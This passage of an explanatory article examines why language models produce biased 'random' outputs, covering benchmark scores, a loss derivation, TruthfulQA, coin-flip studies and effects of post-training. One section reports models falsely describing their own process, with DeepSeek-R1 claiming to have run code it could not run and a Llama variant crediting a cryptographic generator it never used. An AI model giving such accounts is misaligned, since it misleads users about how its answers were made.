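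The same problem affected a practical task. The researchers asked six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, one per conversation, with the correct answer spread evenly over positions A to D. GPT-4o put the correct answer at B in 46.8% of questions and at D in 5.5%.

However, a list can contain each digit equally often without being random. A list that repeats 0 to 9 in order a hundred times does this, but it is entirely predictable. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists of digits looked uniform overall but had biases in their order. Asking for a list and using only its first number may therefore help very little.

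### How UnpredictaBench scores a model

The broadest test of one-at-a-time sampling comes from Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UNPREDICTABENCH*. It has 448 tasks. Some name a probability distribution, some describe a situation (how many of six components fail an inspection?), some ask for a possible output of a short program, and some ask for a shuffled list. The main score, KS@100, works as follows:

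1. The model answers a task 100 times, in separate conversations.
2. A program draws 10,000 values from the correct distribution.
3. For every value x, the scorer compares the share of the model's answers that are no larger than x with the same share of the program's values. The largest gap is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which gives the score its name.
4. The model fails the task if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times.
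5. KS@100 is the percentage of tasks that the model does not fail.

With these sample sizes, a gap has to exceed about 0.22 to count as a failure. If the task is to pick a random number from 1 to 10, a model that always answers 7 never gives a number from 1 to 6, while a fair source does so 60% of the time. The gap is 0.6, so the model fails. If a model picks 7 in 28% of its answers and splits the rest evenly, 48% of its answers are from 1 to 6, and the gap is only 0.12. The test would therefore usually miss a preference as strong as the one in the human surveys.

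In the main test, which used a temperature of 1 with reasoning switched off, Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super scored highest among the models at 32.64%, followed by GPT-4o at 23.90%. GPT-5.4 scored 15.18% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.70%, both below the very small Qwen3.5 2B at 17.67%. Python's random number generator scored 100% on the same tasks.

A model can get a low score because it doesn't know the right distribution, rather than because it can't sample from one it knows. For example, some tasks require working out what a piece of code does to several random values. The shuffling tasks test sampling more directly, because putting up to five items in random order takes no statistical knowledge. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed all of them, while Qwen3.5 2B passed 37%.

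Abaskohi and colleagues also switched reasoning on for four models, though not for GPT-5.4 or Claude. Three gained between 1 and 3.5 points, and the fourth gained nothing. Asking for ten values per reply helped much more, raising Nemotron-3 Super from about 35% to 52% in that comparison. Asking for 35 values gave Nemotron a smaller gain. The result that no model passes 40% therefore applies to requests for one value at a time.

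### Why a higher temperature is not a cure

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities but keeps their order, so the model's favourite number remains the most likely. Suppose a model gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and shares the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine numbers. At a temperature of 2, 7 still has a probability of 0.5, five times what it would have if all ten numbers were equally likely. The probabilities approach equality only as the temperature grows without limit.

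If the target is uneven, as with the 70% coin, even flat probabilities would be wrong. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* tested GPT-4o and Gemma 3 at four temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. When the samples came from separate conversations, the only pass was GPT-4o's on one distribution, at temperature 1.2. When asked for a list at that temperature, GPT-4o wrote unreadable text for three of the 15 distributions.

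A moderate increase in temperature can still help. Nemotron-3 Super's average over two groups of UnpredictaBench tasks rose from 5% at a temperature of 0.1 to 34% at 1 and almost 40% at 1.2, but stopped improving above that.

### The newest chatbots, and whether they run a program

Tests of the newest models are small and informal. *AI si vždy z čísel mezi 1 a 10 vybere 7*, on the Czech technology site Root.cz, describes asking six models, including GPT-6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4, for a number between 1 and 10. They were asked in Czech and in English, with reasoning on where possible, and every answer was 7, though the prompt did not contain the word "random". In *Asked ChatGPT for a number between 1 and 100?*, Arora (2026) got 73, then 42 on another try.

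*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* found an exception to this pattern. Most models' four-digit PINs were nearly uniform on the paper's index of randomness, although the same models favoured 3, 7, −3 and −7 when picking between −10 and 10. Detecting a favourite among 10,000 possible PINs also takes far more answers.

A chatbot could avoid the problem by running a random number generator and reporting the result. The Czech answers show no sign of this, since a working generator would produce twelve 7s in a row only once in a trillion attempts. The site used duck.ai, which offers models from several companies. Those companies' own apps may give the models tools that duck.ai does not.

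A model's account of how it picked a number is poor evidence of how it actually did so. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning includes a plan to use Python's generator, but that does not show that any code ran. Coronado-Blázquez found that DeepSeek-R1 suggested a Python function in more than 60% of its reasoning and often claimed to have run it, although it could not run code in that set-up. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), one reply from a version of Llama 3.3 retrained to give more varied answers attributes the number 53 to a "cryptographically strong pseudorandom number generator". Before retraining, the model had picked 53 four times out of four.

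## Why a predictor of human text repeats human errors

The third step in the argument from imitation is that training makes a model reproduce the regularities in human text. A short proof supports this step for pretraining, and the proof applies to people's errors as much as to their knowledge.

### The answer with the lowest loss

During pretraining, the training procedure scores each prediction with a loss of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61 nats. Training lowers the average loss over the whole text.

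Suppose that after a certain kind of passage, token x comes next in a share p(x) of cases, and the model gives it a probability of q(x). The average loss is

loss = −Σ p(x) ln q(x),

where Σ means the sum over all tokens. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same formula for whole documents.

A model that matches the text exactly still has a loss of −Σ p ln p, because nobody can fully predict what people write. Any other set of probabilities adds Σ p ln(p/q) to that. The addition can't be negative, because ln y is never greater than y − 1:

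Σ p ln(p/q) = −Σ p ln(q/p) ≥ −Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ p − Σ q = 0.

The last step works because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The two sides are equal only when q equals p for every token, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the text, whether or not the text is correct.

For a simplified example, suppose that whenever people write down a random number from 1 to 10, they write 7 with a probability of 0.28 and each of the other nine numbers with a probability of 0.08. A model that matches them has an average loss of

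0.28 × (−ln 0.28) + 9 × 0.08 × (−ln 0.08) ≈ 0.3564 + 1.8185 ≈ 2.17.

The table compares this with three other models.

| Model | Probability of 7 | Probability of each other number | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people | 0.28 | 0.08 | 2.17 |
| Says 7 half the time | 0.50 | 0.056 | 2.28 |
| Correct | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Says 7 nine times in ten | 0.90 | 0.011 | 3.27 |

Pretraining therefore penalises the right answer. A model that started out with ten equal probabilities could lower its loss by learning to favour 7.

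Pretraining also penalises exaggeration, though moderate exaggeration adds little to the loss. A model could output 7 up to about 53% of the time and still have a lower loss than the correct model. At 90%, the penalty is more than eight times that of the correct model. A model that always output 7 would have an infinite loss, because it would assign zero probability to other numbers that people write. The formula therefore can't explain why some chatbots output 7 in 80% or 97% of their answers, which may be a result of post-training.

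Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect even an imperfect model to come close to matching human text. To apply their argument to the example, we multiply the model's probability of 7 by a factor s and rescale all ten probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the loss changes at a rate of q(7) − p(7). If the model's probability of 7 is 0.9, the rate is 0.62, so lowering the probability reduces the loss. If it is 0.1, the rate is −0.18, so raising it reduces the loss. As long as the model is flexible enough to make this one change, training should push the rate towards zero.

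Kalai and colleagues conclude that pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, whose probabilities agree with actual frequencies. They reprint OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. This supports the derivation only loosely, because multiple-choice questions have right answers, which random numbers don't, and because the calibration in their proof is a weaker condition than matching the text, which the correct model in the table would also satisfy.

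### Situations that the text rarely contains

The loss is an average over the whole text, so a situation that appears a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as one that appears once. The model sees many examples of common situations but has to generalise from other text to handle rare ones, and the proof doesn't determine how it will do that.

A language model can make errors that nobody made before it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that a calibrated model will invent facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, at a rate close to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every date in the text is correct. They consider it too obvious to need a proof that models also copy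 errors from their training text ("garbage in, garbage out"). An error in a model's answer is therefore evidence that the model inherited it from people only if people make the same error.

Even a regularity that a model does learn from text need not be a human error. *Benford's Curse* (2025) examines Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many real collections of numbers:

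P(first digit is d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

In many collections of numbers, the first digit is 1 about 30% of the time and 7 less than 6% of the time. Researchers found a similar skew towards small digits in a public corpus of 22.4 terabytes, then gave models seven kinds of numerical problem whose correct answers used all digits equally often. Mistral-7B, a small model, produced too many small digits, in a pattern close to that of the corpus. The comparison is indirect because the corpus is newer than the model, but it suggests that a model can pick up a bias from text in which every number is correct.

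The same law makes it unlikely that models output 7 simply because the digit is common. If they followed overall digit frequencies, they would output 1. Coronado-Blázquez likewise argues that the models' favourites don't come from simple counts of numbers in the training data. He thinks models learn which numbers appear in contexts where people choose at random. The derivation would predict this, since p is the share of cases after a given kind of passage and not in the text as a whole. But the text must also contain enough such passages.

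### Myths and their corrections

Human text contains corrections as well as errors. Some people write that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and others write that this is a superstition. A model with the lowest possible loss would reproduce both claims, each in the kind of passage where it usually appears.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was an early test of this, using 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. It looked for "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that the training text makes likely. If models learn falsehoods by imitation, a larger model should give more of them because it predicts text better. In the GPT-3 family, the share of true answers fell from 37.0% for the smallest model (350 million parameters) to 20.4% for the largest (175 billion). When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model defined a mirror, while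 the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

Part of this decline comes from the scoring, which counted any answer that avoided stating a falsehood as true. That included "I have no comment" and pointless answers, which small models gave more often. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with size, from 14.2% to 18.2%. The larger model was better at answering the question, but it usually answered with the myth.

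Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to remove the misconception. GPT-3 wrongly answered that fortune cookies come from China but correctly answered that chocolate chip cookies come from the United States. On the altered questions, larger models did better than smaller ones. This is good evidence for imitation, because the two sets of questions have the same form and differ mainly in whether a popular myth exists. The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers inferred what the training text contained from the models' answers.

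They also tested how the text before a question changed the largest model's answers.

| Text before the question | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions with correct answers (the default) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| The opening of a blog post | 35.7% | 86.9% | 24.0% |
| A professor with instructions to avoid common myths | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Answers from a conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

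The professor's instructions nearly tripled the share of true answers, but they also required the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. Most of the gain came from true but uninformative answers, which rose from about 2% to 37%. The conspiracy theorist shows the effect of context more cleanly. With the same model and questions, the share of true and informative answers fell by about two-fifths.

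This no longer describes how current models perform. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reports that the most capable models now tend to get the highest scores. It attributes part of this to post-training aimed at truthfulness, but adds that larger base models also seem to do better than smaller ones. It expresses less certainty about whether this holds when models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

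The improvement in base models goes against the simple prediction that better imitation means more falsehoods, but not against the derivation. A better predictor should also be better at recognising passages in which people give the correct answer, and a quiz question may signal such a passage. This makes the derivation hard to test, because it fits either result unless somebody measures how often the myth and the correction follow similar questions in the training text.

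A model can read a myth about mirrors many times in nearly the same words. Biases in random choices are harder to explain, because hardly anybody writes that a coin should switch sides 60% of the time. A model would have to learn that habit from examples or put it together from something else.

### Looking for coin flips to copy

Van Koevering and Kleinberg searched four collections of text for sequences of at least ten coin flips written with the letters H and T. They searched 500,000 documents from C4, a large collection of web pages, 500,000 from Wikipedia, 115,000 from a question-and-answer site about statistics, and a million from Dolma, an open corpus for training language models. The statistics site had 13 genuine sequences, totaling 161 flips, and the other collections had at most two each.

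The paper calls these numbers negligible next to trillions of training tokens, and concludes that models can't have memorised examples of coin flips. That is probably right, but the search is less conclusive than it sounds. At Dolma's rate of two per million documents, a corpus of a billion documents would contain about 2,000 sequences. The search probably also missed flips written as 0s and 1s.

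The 13 genuine sequences of coin flips switched between heads and tails on 58.3% of flips, within the range that psychologists found for people. They are too few to prove much, but the coin flips that appear in text seem to contain the human error, as they must for the argument from imitation to hold.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg also counted pairs of letters in six much larger corpora. After an H, the next letter in an H/T sequence was another H between 62% and 81% of the time, which is the opposite of over-alternation. But most of these letters have nothing to do with coins. They retrieved 2,202 documents from Dolma that contained short H/T patterns, and about 65% were code, while none had words about coin flips near the letters. The count therefore shows that models did not get their switching habit from the letters H and T in general, but it doesn't show how people write coin flips.

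The search also failed to explain why Llama 3 opens nearly every sequence with HTHH. Of 54 shorter sequences on the statistics site, three began that way, about as many as chance would produce. The most common opening was HHHH, with 14, perhaps because people who discuss probability like to write about long runs. Llama 3.1 divides text into tokens the same way as Llama 3 but has no fixed opening, so the researchers attribute the difference to training, though they could not trace it further.

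### Continuing a sequence

A model that had memorised whole sequences of coin flips should be able to finish one from its beginning. To test this, Van Koevering and Kleinberg collected 50 sequences from each of five models, then gave each model the first four or ten flips and asked for the rest. The new flips agreed with the originals at 46% to 54% of positions, about what two unrelated sequences would give, and no continuation matched its original exactly.

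This rules out models reciting sequences from a fixed stock. They could still have learned looser patterns from examples, such as how often to switch, because two sequences can switch equally often and still agree at only half their positions.

The continuations resembled the originals in how often each pair of flips occurred, with correlations from 0.20 for GPT-3.5 to 0.79 for Gemma 2. The researchers suggest that models pick up the local statistics of the flips in the prompt and continue in the same style. But some of the correlation could arise simply because the same model wrote both the originals and the continuations, so any constant habit of switching would appear in both.

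Llama 3.1 sometimes writes two coin flips, such as HT, as one token, but over-alternation doesn't seem to depend on these double tokens. It still appears when spaces separate the flips, which makes each flip a separate token in all the models Van Koevering and Kleinberg examined. They also blocked double tokens and found no significant change in the switching rate (62.4% before and 64.0% after), but this test is weak evidence because the model wrote no double tokens with that prompt format even when it was free to.

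### The same habit under eight descriptions

The eight versions of the task are the researchers' main evidence that the habit applies to randomness in general. Besides the die rolls, random walks and patient assignments mentioned earlier, the prompts described ordinary coin flips, a random string of bits, draws from a probability distribution, an example in a statistics textbook and a coin that lands heads 50% of the time.

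All eight prompts asked for the answers as H and T. For the die, H stood for odd and T for even, and for the walk, H meant a step to the right. A model that associates Hs and Ts with coin flips might therefore have used the same habit each time, whatever the description. A stronger test would change the letters too. GPT-3.5 almost never repeated a digit in Harrison's task, which had no H or T, so the habit may not depend on those letters. But avoiding repeats among ten digits may have a different cause from switching between two letters.

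The patient prompt produced the most switching, but again the text contains no obvious pattern for the models to copy. In 16,611 documents with clinical language from the statistics site, the researchers found 1,679 sequences of two alternating or repeating symbols, which switched only 32.6% of the time. They suspect the models learned this pattern instead from descriptions of procedure, such as "block randomization".

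In block randomisation, researchers divide patients into small blocks and assign half of each block to each group. With blocks of two, the second patient always goes to the opposite group from the first, and each new block starts at random, so the sequence switches groups 75% of the time on average. With blocks of four, it switches 62.5% of the time. A model that had learned how real trials work could therefore switch too often without copying a human error. Its answer would still be wrong for this prompt, which asked for random assignment with equal probabilities, but it would be a poor example of an inherited cognitive bias.

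### Looking inside the models

Van Koevering and Kleinberg also examined the models' internal activity. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's next flip from those numbers. Across four models, the probes were right 61% to 89% of the time, and they did about as well at the first layer as at the last. The researchers call this accuracy "near-ceiling", but that description fits only the highest figure.

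The researchers then tried the "logit lens", which takes the internal numbers from an earlier layer and converts them directly into token probabilities, a step the model normally applies only after its last layer. At the first layer, this predicted the next flip less accurately than chance. It became accurate only near the last layer, where it was right 66% to 89% of the time. They conclude that models encode the bias in early layers but express it in late ones.

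The early result may have a simpler explanation. The first layer contains little more than the identity of the latest token, but if a model switches on 65% of flips, a probe can be right 65% of the time by reading the last flip and predicting the other side. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 switched on 65% of flips in the researchers' format test, and its probe scored 63% at the first layer. The logit lens at that layer may predict that the last letter will repeat, which would be wrong whenever the model switches. For Gemma 2, the first-layer scores were 69% for the probe and 31% for the lens. These add up to 100%, as they would if the probe always predicted a switch and the lens always predicted a repeat. The probes may therefore show only that the first layer encodes the last flip, not that the model already plans to alternate.

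### What a general idea of randomness would have to be

Van Koevering and Kleinberg found no examples for the model to copy, so they conclude that the bias must generalise from "a broader learned representation of binary randomness". To explain the results, this representation would have to become active when a prompt asks for random output, whatever the subject or symbols, and lower the probability of repeating the last outcome.

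People expect random sequences to change often, and a model would have to learn this expectation from text other than coin flips. Plausible sources include descriptions of random things as mixed or patternless, claims that a win is due after several losses, and strings of characters that people typed to look random. A model trained to predict such text could learn to associate "random" with frequent change, even if it had seen few coin flips written by people.

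This remains a conjecture. Researchers could test it by switching off the relevant part of a model and checking whether over-alternation disappears from coins, dice and digits together. They could also train two similar models, one of them on text without such descriptions, and compare their flips. Van Koevering and Kleinberg did neither, and they acknowledge that their analyses don't separate the effects of training data, instruction tuning and other possible causes. The smaller version of Llama 3 also fits the conjecture badly, because it switched too rarely when asked for flips without spaces, and a general idea of randomness should not depend on spacing.

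### Copying choices that a prompt describes

Text can also describe people's choices without being an example of them, as psychology papers do. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested whether such descriptions are enough to produce a bias. They ran four studies on GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5-72B, with 100 separate conversations per model in each condition.

The first study used two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The prompt reported that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and gave similar examples with larger sums. The model then chose between a guaranteed sum in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. Both models tended to favour the currency that people preferred. This preference affected the choice in 37.5% of conversations when following it did not reduce the expected winnings, and in 17.0% when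 following it halved them.

The second study swapped the amounts, so that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone who valued the currencies equally would choose the 12 Tenits, so the choice doesn't show a preference for Tenits. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o's explanations always described people as preferring Tenits.

Yechiam and Tarabeih see this as copying without logic, but the prompt also stated that people "tend to treat them differently". A reader who trusts that statement has some reason to take even these bad examples as evidence of a preference. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have drawn the same conclusion.

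The other two studies concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Researchers usually measure it with λ, the weight of a loss divided by the weight of an equal gain. Someone offered a coin toss that wins $6 or loses a set amount will accept if λ times the loss is less than $6. With a λ of 1, they will risk any amount under $6, and with a λ of 2, only amounts under $3.

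In the third study, the prompt described a fictitious experiment in which people either avoided losses or sought gains. GPT-4o's average λ was about 1.24 when the prompt described loss-averse people and 1.07 when it described gain-seekers. For Qwen, the figures were 1.74 and about 0.93. Changing the number of participants in the experiment from 10,583 to 43 made almost no difference, although the smaller experiment is much weaker evidence about people in general.

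The fourth study gave the models the abstracts of three real papers that pooled earlier research on loss aversion and reported average λ values of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The higher the reported average, the more loss aversion the models' choices showed. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after the first abstract and 1.04 after the last. Qwen's λ changed much less, from 1.17 to 1.05. When GPT-4o received the full papers instead, its λ was 1.52 after the first and 1.08 after the last.

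According to Yechiam and Tarabeih, the papers clearly describe loss aversion as a bias, so a reader who understood them should avoid it. They suggest that research on biases could become a self-fulfilling prophecy when models read it. However, the prompt for this study told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below". A model that follows this instruction has little to base its answers on except how the participants behaved, so it may answer as they did because of the instruction more than because of bias. The third study is better evidence on this point, because its prompt simply described the experiment and then asked for the model's own decisions.

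All four studies put the text in the prompt. Their results show that models can turn a report of people's choices into similar choices of their own, which is one way that training on psychology papers could produce a bias. But the results may not carry over to training, where a paper is one document among billions rather than nearly all the model has to work with. GPT-4o's training text probably included a lot about loss aversion, which economists and psychologists have written about since 1979. Yet its average λ was only 1.09 when the prompt contained no paper, and a λ of 1 means no loss aversion.

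## What each stage of training adds to the bias

Post-training may be why some chatbots pick 7 as a random number far more often than people do. Researchers can look for its effect by comparing a base model with its post-trained versions, which share the same pretraining.

### Judgement biases before and after tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Instructed to Bias*, using the GPT-3, T5 and Mistral-7B model families. They tested for belief bias and two biases that affect choices.

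The first, the certainty effect, is the extra weight people give to a sure gain. People tend to choose a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but they also tend to choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so the standard theory of rational choice requires people to choose the same prize both times.

In the decoy effect, people choosing between two products become more likely to pick one of them when a third product is added that is clearly worse than that one.

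The score is the share of answers that match a target option when the biasing detail is present, minus the share that match it when the detail is absent. In one test the target is the sure gain, and in another it is the product that beats the decoy. For belief bias, the target is the correct answer, and the researchers compared arguments about real things with arguments about invented ones, such as "zint".

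| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments | Decoy, expensive target | Decoy, cheaper target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
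| Flan-T5 (tuned) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct (tuned) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

On the first three tests, every tuned model showed more bias than its base model. The researchers conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies these biases.

However, a base model can also score near zero because it doesn't follow the task. A model that calls every argument valid scores 0 on both belief tests. In the decoy test, a program that picks at random chooses the target half the time from two products and a third of the time from three, so it scores −0.17. The GPT-3 base model scored −0.15 and −0.17, which suggests it was choosing almost at random. Tuning teaches a model to answer the question in the prompt, and many biases can't appear until the model does that.

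The decoy results are mixed even for the tuned models. Flan-T5 moved away from an expensive target and towards a cheap one, which looks more like a general shift to cheap products than a decoy effect. A model could also get a belief score above zero just by reasoning better about familiar things than about unfamiliar ones such as "zint".

Tuning may also remove errors. Kraishan cites a study by Hagendorff and colleagues in which the intuitive biases of earlier GPT models were weaker or absent in ChatGPT.

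### Swapping the instruction data

If a bias appears after tuning, the model may have learned it from the instruction data, or tuning may have brought out something the model had already learned. In 2025, Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by swapping instruction data between models, a method they call cross-tuning.

The researchers used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the dataset normally used to tune each one. OLMo's was Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations between users and assistants. T5's was Flan, which turns more than 1,000 language tasks into single questions and answers. The researchers tuned each model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds. The seed affects the order of the training examples and some starting values, so differences between the three runs show how much of a result is due to chance.

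The two models suited the experiment because ordinary tuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions. On belief bias with valid arguments, T5's score had risen from −0.03 to 0.50, while OLMo's had fallen from 0.04 to −0.32. On the certainty effect, T5's had risen from 0.09 to 0.17, while OLMo's had fallen from 0.00 to −0.13. OLMo is therefore an exception to the 2023 finding that tuning strengthens these biases. After the swap, most OLMo versions still scored below zero on both tests, and most T5 versions still scored above zero.

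For a broader comparison, the researchers scored each model on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, and treated the scores as coordinates. Models with similar biases are then close together. They asked whether the models grouped more naturally by base model or by instruction data, using a measure called the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the models in the other group, then

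silhouette = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b).

Averaged over all models, the score is near 1 for tight, separate groups and near 0 for groups that overlap heavily.

| How the models are grouped | Silhouette | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
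| By an algorithm, from the scores alone | 0.104 | 1.203 | 1.334 |

Grouping by base model fit clearly better than grouping by instruction data. This held when the researchers replaced the 32 scores with about 6,000 scores for individual scenarios, though the gap was smaller (0.066 against 0.034). With those scores, the algorithm's two groups matched the two base models with only two exceptions.

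The groups are loose, however, since models with different bases were only 12% further apart than models with the same base. Models trained on different instruction data were 4% further apart than models trained on the same data. Itzhak and colleagues write that models "overwhelmingly retain their pretraining biases", but most of the distance between two models remains even when they share a base.

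Some of that difference is due to chance. Some biases were near zero with one random seed and much stronger with another. Scores averaged over three seeds correlated with those of the original tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5, a moderate match at best.

The method may also have exaggerated the role of pretraining. To save computing, the researchers used LoRA, which keeps the base model's parameters fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Lighter tuning probably leaves more of the base model's pattern in place. But the researchers checked that their models kept at least 85% of the original tuning's improvement on a general knowledge test. They also found the same grouping in 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models that others had tuned in full.

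OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the "pretraining" effect includes those differences as well as differences in training text. Because the main experiment stopped at instruction tuning, it can't show what training on people's preferences adds.

### One base model and four recipes

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions of it, at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Three versions are successive stages of Tulu 3, an open recipe that starts with instruction tuning, continues with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable, and ends with reinforcement learning. The fourth is Meta's Instruct version, which combines instruction tuning and DPO with rejection sampling, a way of training on the best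 of several answers.

The researchers asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 usable answers. The base model already gave 7 most often, but its answers were fairly evenly spread. After post-training, 7 became much more common, and the chi-squared statistic, which here measures how far the answers are from an even spread, rose roughly tenfold or more. Meta's version gave 7 most of the time. Instruction tuning alone had the smallest effect of the four post-training recipes.

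The 70-billion-parameter models were less even than the smaller ones, including the base models. The base model received its request as plain text and the others in their chat format, so the format may explain some of the difference between them. But tuning probably makes models less even in general, since Ansari compared 15 base models with their instruction-following versions and found this change in all 15.

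West and Potts also asked for lists of ten numbers. All the models then used the numbers more evenly, and at 70 billion parameters the three Tulu versions were more even than the base model. They managed this mostly by avoiding repeats. The probability that ten fair draws from eleven values contain no repeats is

(11 × 10 × 9 × … × 2) ÷ 11^10 ≈ 0.0015,

or 0.15%. A fair source averages 3.2 repeats in a list of ten. The base model most often produced three, but every post-trained version most often produced none. A list of ten different numbers leaves out only one of the eleven, so the counts come out nearly even. People avoid repeats too, and here the habit became dominant only after post-training.

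### Games against an opponent who knows the odds

A predictable player loses at rock-paper-scissors. West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that read the model's probabilities and played whatever beat the model's most likely move. They also tested hide-and-seek, in which the program searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

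| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8 billion | Rock-paper-scissors, 70 billion | Hide-and-seek, 8 billion | Hide-and-seek, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, instruction tuning only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
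| Meta's Instruct version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model did best in all four columns, though it was far from random. At 70 billion parameters, it lost 49.4% of its rock-paper-scissors rounds and won 34.4%, while Meta's Instruct version lost 67.1% and won 17.0%.

In rock-paper-scissors, Tulu's scores dropped most during DPO, which trains on preferences. In hide-and-seek, they dropped most during instruction tuning, before the model had trained on any preferences, so preference training can't be the whole cause of the added predictability. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed the scores by about five points at most.

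Instruction tuning normally uses the same loss as pretraining, so it should train a model to match the spread of answers in its examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that instruction tuning can leave a model's answers too similar or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset. Tulu's examples may have contained too little variety for a game of hiding, but West and Potts did not test this.

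The post-trained models also favored one move more strongly after a win or a tie than after a loss, which the base models did not do consistently. The researchers compare this pattern to how people grow more confident after a good result.

### What people prefer in a poem

West and Potts then asked people to judge four-line poems by three of the 70-billion-parameter models: the base model, Meta's Instruct version and the full Tulu version. For each of four topics, such as coffee and sleep, they held separate contests for the most original poem, the most pleasant and the one people preferred. Each contest had 15 poems and 60 pairwise comparisons.

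The base model won all four contests for originality and none for pleasantness. It won one of the four for preference, but its poems had a median rank of only 10.5 out of 15. Preference correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08. These correlations are rough because each poem appeared in only about eight comparisons on average, but they suggest that a model trained to produce what people prefer would learn to write pleasant poems rather than surprising ones.

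### How a taste for the typical becomes a near-certainty

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, turn a similar idea into a formula. They assume that raters reward an answer y partly for its usefulness u(y) and partly for being typical. They measure typicality by the base model's probability p(y), since a base model gives familiar text a high probability. The reward is then

r(y) = u(y) + α ln p(y),

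where α is the weight that raters give to typicality. The paper's version has another term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels out.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the base model. If q(y) is the new model's probability of y, training maximises

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, let q\*(y) be p(y) × e^(r(y)/β), divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The expression then becomes

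β ln Z − β Σ q(y) ln(q(y)/q\*(y)).

The first term doesn't depend on q. The sum in the second has the same form as the extra loss in the pretraining derivation, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals q\*. The best model is therefore q\*. Substituting the reward gives

q\*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(u(y)/β).

When several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so the result is the base model's distribution over those answers, raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled to add up to 1. If raters like typical answers at all, the power is greater than 1 and the distribution becomes sharper.

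All ten numbers are equally good answers to a request for a random number from 1 to 10. Suppose again that the base model gives 7 a probability of 0.28 and each other number 0.08. With a power of 3.5,

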